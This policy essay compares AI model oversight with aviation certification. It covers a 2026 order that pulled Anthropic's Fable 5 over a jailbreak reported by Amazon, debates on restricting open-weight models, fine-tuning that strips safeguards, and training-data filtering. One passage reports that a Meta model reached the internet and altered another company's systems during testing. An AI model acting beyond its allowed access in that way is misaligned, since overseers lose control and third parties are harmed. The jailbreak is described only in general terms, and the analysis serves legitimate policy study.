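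### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable did very little to limit what attackers could do.

Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit. But two security experts supported its view. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said the prompts were for defensive work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had spoken to technical staff involved and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

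The government may have had another reason. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. That would help explain why the order covered Mythos, which vetted partners were already using without Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the suspected access in their discussions of the jailbreak.

### What users lose, and whether an old version will do

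Grounding an aircraft makes its passengers safer unless they drive instead, but withdrawing a model can make some people less safe because defenders lose it along with attackers. Stamos organised an open letter from nearly 150 security leaders asking the government to reverse the order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that allied governments had also been using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns that the episode may push other countries towards open-weight models or models of their own.

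A software company can often go back to an earlier version of a model, unlike an airline with a grounded fleet. Anthropic already does this on a small scale when it sends requests blocked by Fable's classifiers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The older model is probably good enough for many users, such as somebody drafting a letter.

Going back to Opus 4.8 would have been a poor fix for the flaw Amazon reported, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities. Going back works only when the new version introduced the danger, as with a faulty update or a new hacking ability. It can also bring back problems that the newer version had fixed.

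The older version may also be unable to do the work. A security team that needed Mythos's skill would have had no equivalent model to go back to. A hospital would have to check that its assistant still worked with the older model, since its instructions and tests were written for the newer one. A regulator could require developers of widely used models to keep an earlier approved version running for a few months, and require deployers in dangerous fields to test their products with it. Even then, a sudden switch could interrupt an agent mid-task, so a grounding order should let such tasks reach a safe stopping point unless continuing them would cause the harm the order is meant to prevent.

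### The order beside aviation's

| | Airworthiness directive | Emergency order against a certificate | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Rules written for unsafe aircraft and parts | Statute on suspending and revoking certificates | Export-control law |
| Standard | Unsafe condition likely in others of the same design | Safety and the public interest require it | No published standard for an unsafe model |
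| Evidence | FAA publishes the defect and the remedy | FAA states its reasons and must defend them at a hearing | Letter with no details, then verbal evidence |
| Challenge | Propose another remedy or go to court | Independent board, then court | Apply to the same department for a licence or go to court |

The legal basis is the most doubtful part. The letter relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown says the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis, but calls a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world "without precedent".

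The department also had to treat using a model as receiving an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls this "a considerable stretch", because a user gets an answer and never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that a rival might distill the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. But under export rules, showing a foreigner in the United States a program's object code (the version a machine runs) isn't an export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation is therefore a weak reason to treat every conversation with Fable as an export.

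Legion, the legal technology company that had lost access, sued on 23 June, arguing in part that the order exceeded the department's powers. The department lifted the controls a week later. Such cases are hard to win because the export-control statute exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies. The challenger has to show a more basic fault, such as that the department had no power to act at all.

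In a letter to Lutnick, four members of the House, two from each party, focused on the missing standard (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested other models in the same way, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the flaw, and what would end the restriction. The text of an airworthiness directive includes the answers to most of these questions.

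Secrecy was more defensible than it would be in aviation. Attackers can copy a published jailbreak that works, whereas publishing the location of a cracked bolt helps mechanics and hardly anyone else. But this is a reason to keep the details only from the public, not from Anthropic, which needed them to make the repair.

### Who should hold the power?

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, criticised the order in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* three days after it arrived. He thought export-control law offered a "facially plausible" framework, though the letter was not yet public. He argued that the law fits best when it controls the weights themselves. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the flaw. Aviation rules allow for repairs by letting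 an owner fly a grounded aircraft to a workshop.

His larger objection was to a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts". The government had already tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the defence secretary celebrated the new order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to earlier disputes. Later that month the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request. A published standard would make the government's motives matter less, because a court could check whether the model met it. Rozenshtein wants Congress to write one if the government intends to switch models on and off.

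Two days before the letter, Amodei had asked for something similar in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Using the FAA as his template, he argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that fails high safety standards. The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". So Anthropic objected to the June order's procedure and evidence, while repeating that the government should be able to stop unsafe deployments.

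Others distrust the power itself. Just Security quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as calling the order a significant escalation in "centralization of control over advanced computation". He also said Anthropic had invited such controls.

In a framework published the same month, Anthropic (2026) offers lawmakers several ways to limit the power. One would require an agency to ask a court before restricting a model already in use. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could restrict the model first, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Another option would let the agency act only on a listed violation, such as a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and not on its own assessment of the risk.

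That last limit would go too far. Amazon has a financial interest in Anthropic, so it could not serve as an independent evaluator. If it had found a truly dangerous jailbreak, the agency would have had to wait for someone else to confirm it. The framework's reporting duty is also weaker than aviation's. It allows 15 days to report an incident, and its definition of an incident would not cover a jailbreak that had not yet caused harm. After the June order, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks.

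It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, though perhaps high on the third. A regulator could adopt a version of this scale as its published standard, after checking that the companies had not set the thresholds to suit themselves.

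The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission evaluate the most capable models, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall one, and fine developers that refuse. An American law could add aviation's timetable for emergencies. The regulator would shut the model down first and give the developer its evidence in confidence the same day. The developer would have 48 hours to ask an outside panel whether the emergency was real, and the panel would have five days to answer. Under those rules, Anthropic would have had a decision by 19 June, 11 days before the controls ended. The panel would have to be free to question the government's facts, because otherwise it would help developers as little as the review introduced in 2000 helped pilots.

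## What happens to the chain when weights are published?

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because every copy ran on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control of the copies. Nearly every approval that follows the type certificate depends on someone having that control.

### Heron goes online

Suppose the developer of Heron, the fictional model, wants to publish its weights. A regulator can still review the design first, but it has to treat the published model as a different product. Heron met its hacking condition only because its developer agreed not to let customers fine-tune it. That restriction can't hold after publication, because anyone with the files can fine-tune the model. Further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and any filters outside the weights stay on the developer's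 servers.

The regulator should therefore test the most dangerous version that a capable user could make from the files. Heron would fail, so the regulator could reasonably approve the chatbot and forbid publication. If the developer published the weights anyway, or the testers missed the problem, little of the chain would be left:

| Approval | Heron as a hosted service | Heron after publication |
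|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | Regulator tests weights and safeguards together | Useful only before publication |
| Supplemental type certificate | Developer reports major changes | Anyone can alter the weights and tell nobody |
| Production certificate | Regulator approves the procedures for testing and updates | Each host has its own procedures, or none |
| Airworthiness certificate | Server checks the hash when it loads the file | The check still works, but no register lists the copies |
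| Air carrier certificate | Developer knows its business customers | Companies selling access are easy to find, private users are not |
| Airman certificate | Company can check who gets special access | Nobody checks |
| Data-center licence | Model runs at approved sites | Model runs on any suitable server |
| Airworthiness directive | Developer repairs the model or switches it off | Developer can publish a better version but can't remove the old one |

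A hash would still let an honest hospital confirm that it had the approved file, but it wouldn't make someone with an altered copy disclose it.

Regulators keep slightly more control when the published model is large. Moonshot describes its latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as "3-trillion-parameter-class", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). At 4 bits each, three trillion weights take up 1,500 gigabytes, which would fill most of the memory of three servers with eight H100 chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, those servers would cost $48 an hour. Many users will therefore prefer to buy access from a company that hosts the model, and a regulator could license such companies much like airlines. But a criminal gang can afford $48 an hour, and 24 chips are far too few to attract attention at a cloud company.

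### Homebuilts, plans and small drones

Aviation also lets some aircraft skip most of the chain. An American who builds an aircraft at home needs no type certificate for the design and no production certificate for building it. Amateur builders must do most of the work themselves, for education or recreation. An inspector then examines the finished aircraft, and the FAA issues an experimental airworthiness certificate with operating limits. The pilot must typically spend the first 25 or 40 flight hours in a test area away from towns. The aircraft can never carry passengers or cargo for hire, and it must display the word "experimental" where people boarding will see it. Roughly 30,000 amateur-built aircraft are on the American register.

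Designers can sell plans for these aircraft without any certificate, and builders can depart from the plans. The singer John Denver died in October 1997 in a Long-EZ, an aircraft that the engineer Burt Rutan had designed for home construction. The builder had put the fuel selector behind the pilot's left shoulder, not where Rutan's plans showed it. Investigators concluded that Denver lost control while trying to reach it.

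The rules for small drones are even lighter. Hobbyists must register any drone heavier than 250 grams, and it must normally broadcast its identity and position. They must keep it in sight and generally below 400 feet. Ultralights, which are tiny single-seat aircraft, need neither registration nor a certificate, but they can't fly over towns.

These exceptions are tolerable because the aircraft are easy to see and can do only limited damage. An aircraft's registration number identifies its owner. The people most at risk in a homebuilt are usually those who chose to fly in it. The builder's change to Denver's aircraft affected only that aircraft, and anyone who wanted another would have had to build it, which often takes more than a thousand hours.

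Copying Heron's 500 gigabytes over a gigabit connection would take a little over an hour. The copy would have no registration number, and its owner could use it unobserved. Misuse would mostly harm people who had never agreed to the risk, such as patients at a hospital whose network was attacked. Aviation's limits on use don't translate well either. Some developers publish weights under licences that forbid commercial use, much as the FAA forbids carrying passengers for hire, but a criminal would ignore the licence and probably never be caught. A rule against flying over towns has no equivalent on the internet, where distant targets are as easy to reach as nearby ones.

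Aviation regulates the lightest aircraft least, and that part of the system does carry over. An AI regulator could similarly exempt small models that can't do much harm. Unlike a 250-gram weight limit for drones, this limit would have to be revisited often, because small models keep improving.

### How far behind are open models?

The case for restricting publication depends partly on how good the downloadable models are. For each open model, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the time from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index to when the open model's weights came out. Epoch AI did a similar comparison with its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17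 benchmarks and separated those with public questions from those with private ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only hacking and related skills.

| Measure | Open models' lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General index, best American open model (Amazon's Ergo), 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
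| General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months | Barry |

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to ability. These figures exclude models that the closed labs have not released. The lag changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed many American officials in January 2025, had been 130 days behind.

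Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. By Raschka's measure, Ergo had reached the level of Fable 5. Less than six months after the government forced Fable off the market, anyone could download a model of similar general ability. Ergo may be much worse than Fable at hacking, because open models trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability. Still, if a model with Fable's abilities was too dangerous to leave on Anthropic's servers with safeguards, a government should at least want to test such a model before its weights become public.

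Criminals are already using open models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers are combining software designed for testing a company's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer unauthorised access to hosted models. The combination makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

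This is good evidence that open models help attackers, but weaker evidence that restricting them would stop the attacks. The agency didn't separate attacks using open models from those using resold access to closed ones. It also said none of the weaknesses were new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

### The argument over openness

Supporters of licensing worried about publication from the start. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted the files for anyone to download. Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta that June criticising how it had released the model, three months before they proposed their licensing framework. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave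 the spread of dangerous models as one of three reasons for regulating them and discussed licensing as one way to do so.

Microsoft's 2023 plan would in effect have banned publishing highly capable models, although it did not explicitly propose a ban. A chart in the plan limits a licensed model to permitted uses in a licensed data center, with monitoring after release. A developer can't guarantee any of this for a model that people download.

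Critics thought such a ban would be worse than the risk. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, argued in July 2023 that strict licensing would concentrate power, because governments and a few big companies would still have the strongest models while everyone else would lose the chance to study them or build defences. A joint statement organised by Mozilla that October also defended openness as a way to make AI safer through public scrutiny.

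The concern about research is well founded, because outsiders can measure much more when they have the weights. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, needed an open model to find that the way servers add numbers had produced 80 different answers to the same prompt. A government could reduce the loss to research by giving approved researchers access to closed weights, but it would then be choosing the researchers, which is part of what the critics feared.

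In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the U.S. Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. The agency assessed marginal risk, meaning the additional harm people could do with open models compared with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

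Open models trail closed ones by several months, so tests of today's closed models are a rough forecast of what people will be able to download next year. A government that took the NTIA's advice seriously could act on that forecast before the weights came out, which matters because evidence of harm from a published model comes too late to recall it. Monitoring is therefore sensible only if the government tests the closed models thoroughly and has the power to stop a publication.

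The European Union's AI Act lets developers of free and open-source models skip some documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. This exemption does not cover the most capable models, whose developers must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they publish the weights. That limit is reasonable. The European Commission can also request a recall, but a recall would achieve little once the weights are published.

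The White House's voluntary framework, by contrast, exempts open models entirely. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency, also reports that officials might review exempt models later if their abilities increased sharply. Such a review of a model already online could lead to a warning, a patch for the software it can attack, or a stricter rule for its successor.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes the exemption in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). His example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems during testing. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that business decision should excuse it from tests the old model would have needed. He also argues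 that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models, in reply to the objection that users can strip them from open ones. That reply is weaker, because a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data and close the customer's account.

### Remedies before publication

Approval before publication is the only remedy that takes effect before copies spread. It should be stricter than approval of a hosted service, because a mistake is permanent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that current rules are not equipped for models that cannot be recalled, and looks for options between fully open and fully closed. One possibility is to require a developer to host a powerful model for several months before publishing its weights, so that testers and ordinary users can find problems while the developer can still fix them.

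Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after announcing the model. That wait is probably too short, since Meta disclosed the Muse Spark incident 27 days after that model became publicly available. A longer wait would delay honest users, and a competitor in another country might publish first, so a regulator should require one only for models near the frontier.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which a filter had removed documents related to biological weapons.

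The filter worked in two stages. A simple program searched each document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed the roughly 92 percent that contained fewer than two of them. A small AI classifier then determined which of the rest to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search had flagged.

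The filtered models did poorly on questions about the missing biology, but filtering did not hurt their performance on unrelated subjects. The researchers then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing material. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with protections added afterwards. Filtering is harder to undo because the model has to learn the subject, while refusal training leaves the knowledge in place for a little further training to bring back.

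But the protection is limited. The 300 million tokens were only about 1/1,800 of the original training text, and anyone who can start such training can probably afford to continue it. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good material would be harder. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though it contained only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models could also use the missing information when someone included it in the question. An added safeguard reduced this problem, but none of the models withstood further training combined with supplied information.

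These models were far smaller than Kimi or Ergo, and the tests were multiple-choice. Filtering is still the most promising technical remedy for biological risks, because the dangerous knowledge is specialised and appears in a small share of documents. It does not seem to work for general behaviours, such as producing abusive text.

Hacking skill is probably harder to remove, because it uses much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights. But Moonshot says the model rivals the best American ones at programming, so the model probably kept much of the knowledge that hacking depends on. A regulator shouldn't treat a filtered model as safe without testing it.

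### Remedies after publication

A government could also put duties on the sites that distribute weights. MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail a safety assessment, and to enforce the ban through sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who objects that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy replies that gun laws also leave some criminals armed and still save lives.

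Both have a point. After the LLaMA leak, people shared the files directly with one another, without a hosting site. A ban would still make a dangerous model harder to find and run, which would deter careless people and some would-be criminals. It would work better against a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs several servers, than against one that fits on a laptop. But a site can't rely on hashes to recognise forbidden files, because any alteration produces a new hash. It would need to ask uploaders which model they had started from and test suspicious files.

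Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) similarly argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control, but only at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) rejects export controls as ineffective and costly, but also argues that firms that provide access to models have an important role. A fair rule would require a host to act when a regulator identifies a dangerous model, but would not make the host liable for every file it failed to check. That liability might lead small sites to refuse all open models.

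US policymakers were debating broader measures in 2026, including making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. Microsoft's signature may be consistent with its 2023 plan, which covered only the most capable models. Microsoft and Nvidia are not neutral, because both earn money when customers run open models.

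The last remedy is to make misuse less effective. For hacking, this mostly means following the NCSC's recommendations, such as removing forgotten passwords and closing unprotected connections. Defenders also benefit from the lag between closed and open models. If open models trail by six or seven months in cyber capabilities, defenders with access to the best closed models have about that long to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similar tool.

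Security fixes will have to reach users faster than they do now. In a report published in October and listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, researchers found that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Mozilla makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, so it has reason to want both faster updates and open weights. The NCSC's David Chismon has also warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

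A software company can send a fix to a billion machines in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Governments can therefore rely more on defence against hacking than against biological weapons, and should insist on filtering and approval before publication for models that might help with such weapons.

### Models published abroad

None of this binds a developer in another country. Aviation faced a similar problem early because aircraft cross borders. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries accept one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences for international flights if the issuing country's rules meet agreed minimum standards. A French airliner can therefore land in New York without an American certificate.

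Designs need a further approval. When an American airline wants to buy an Airbus, the FAA validates the European type certificate, relying on much of the European agency's work and checking selected points. Recognition depends on trust, and a country can refuse to grant it. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, but an American airline would still need FAA approval to put one into service. China doesn't have to follow the FAA either, and it grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, two days before the FAA did.

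AI has no equivalent system of recognition. Government institutes from several countries have tested models together, but they issue no approvals for others to recognise. Even a good system would leave a gap. A country that rejects a foreign aircraft can keep it out of its airspace, but anyone in Ohio can download a model that a company in Beijing has just published.

Restricting only domestic developers could also backfire. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push universities, startups and foreign governments towards Chinese models. This is a strong argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against testing a few of the most capable models, because testing would delay some releases without stopping them.

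So far the United States government has mainly controlled its own purchases. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) described procurement bans and technical measures in October, but no general ban on Chinese open models. A procurement ban keeps a model out of government offices, much as leaving an aircraft off an airline's operations specifications keeps it out of that airline's schedule, but it doesn't stop criminals from using the model.

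MacCarthy would require both open and closed models to pass American safety tests before entering the American market, and would use this requirement as leverage in talks with China that were due to begin in September. The leverage would be modest, because Moonshot earns money from American companies such as Cursor but gives its weights away and could keep doing so without that income. An agreement might be easier to reach if it covered only biological weapons. Each government could test its own country's models before publication, share its testing method and hold back any model that failed. Both would have reason to comply, since neither could recall such a model once its weights were published.
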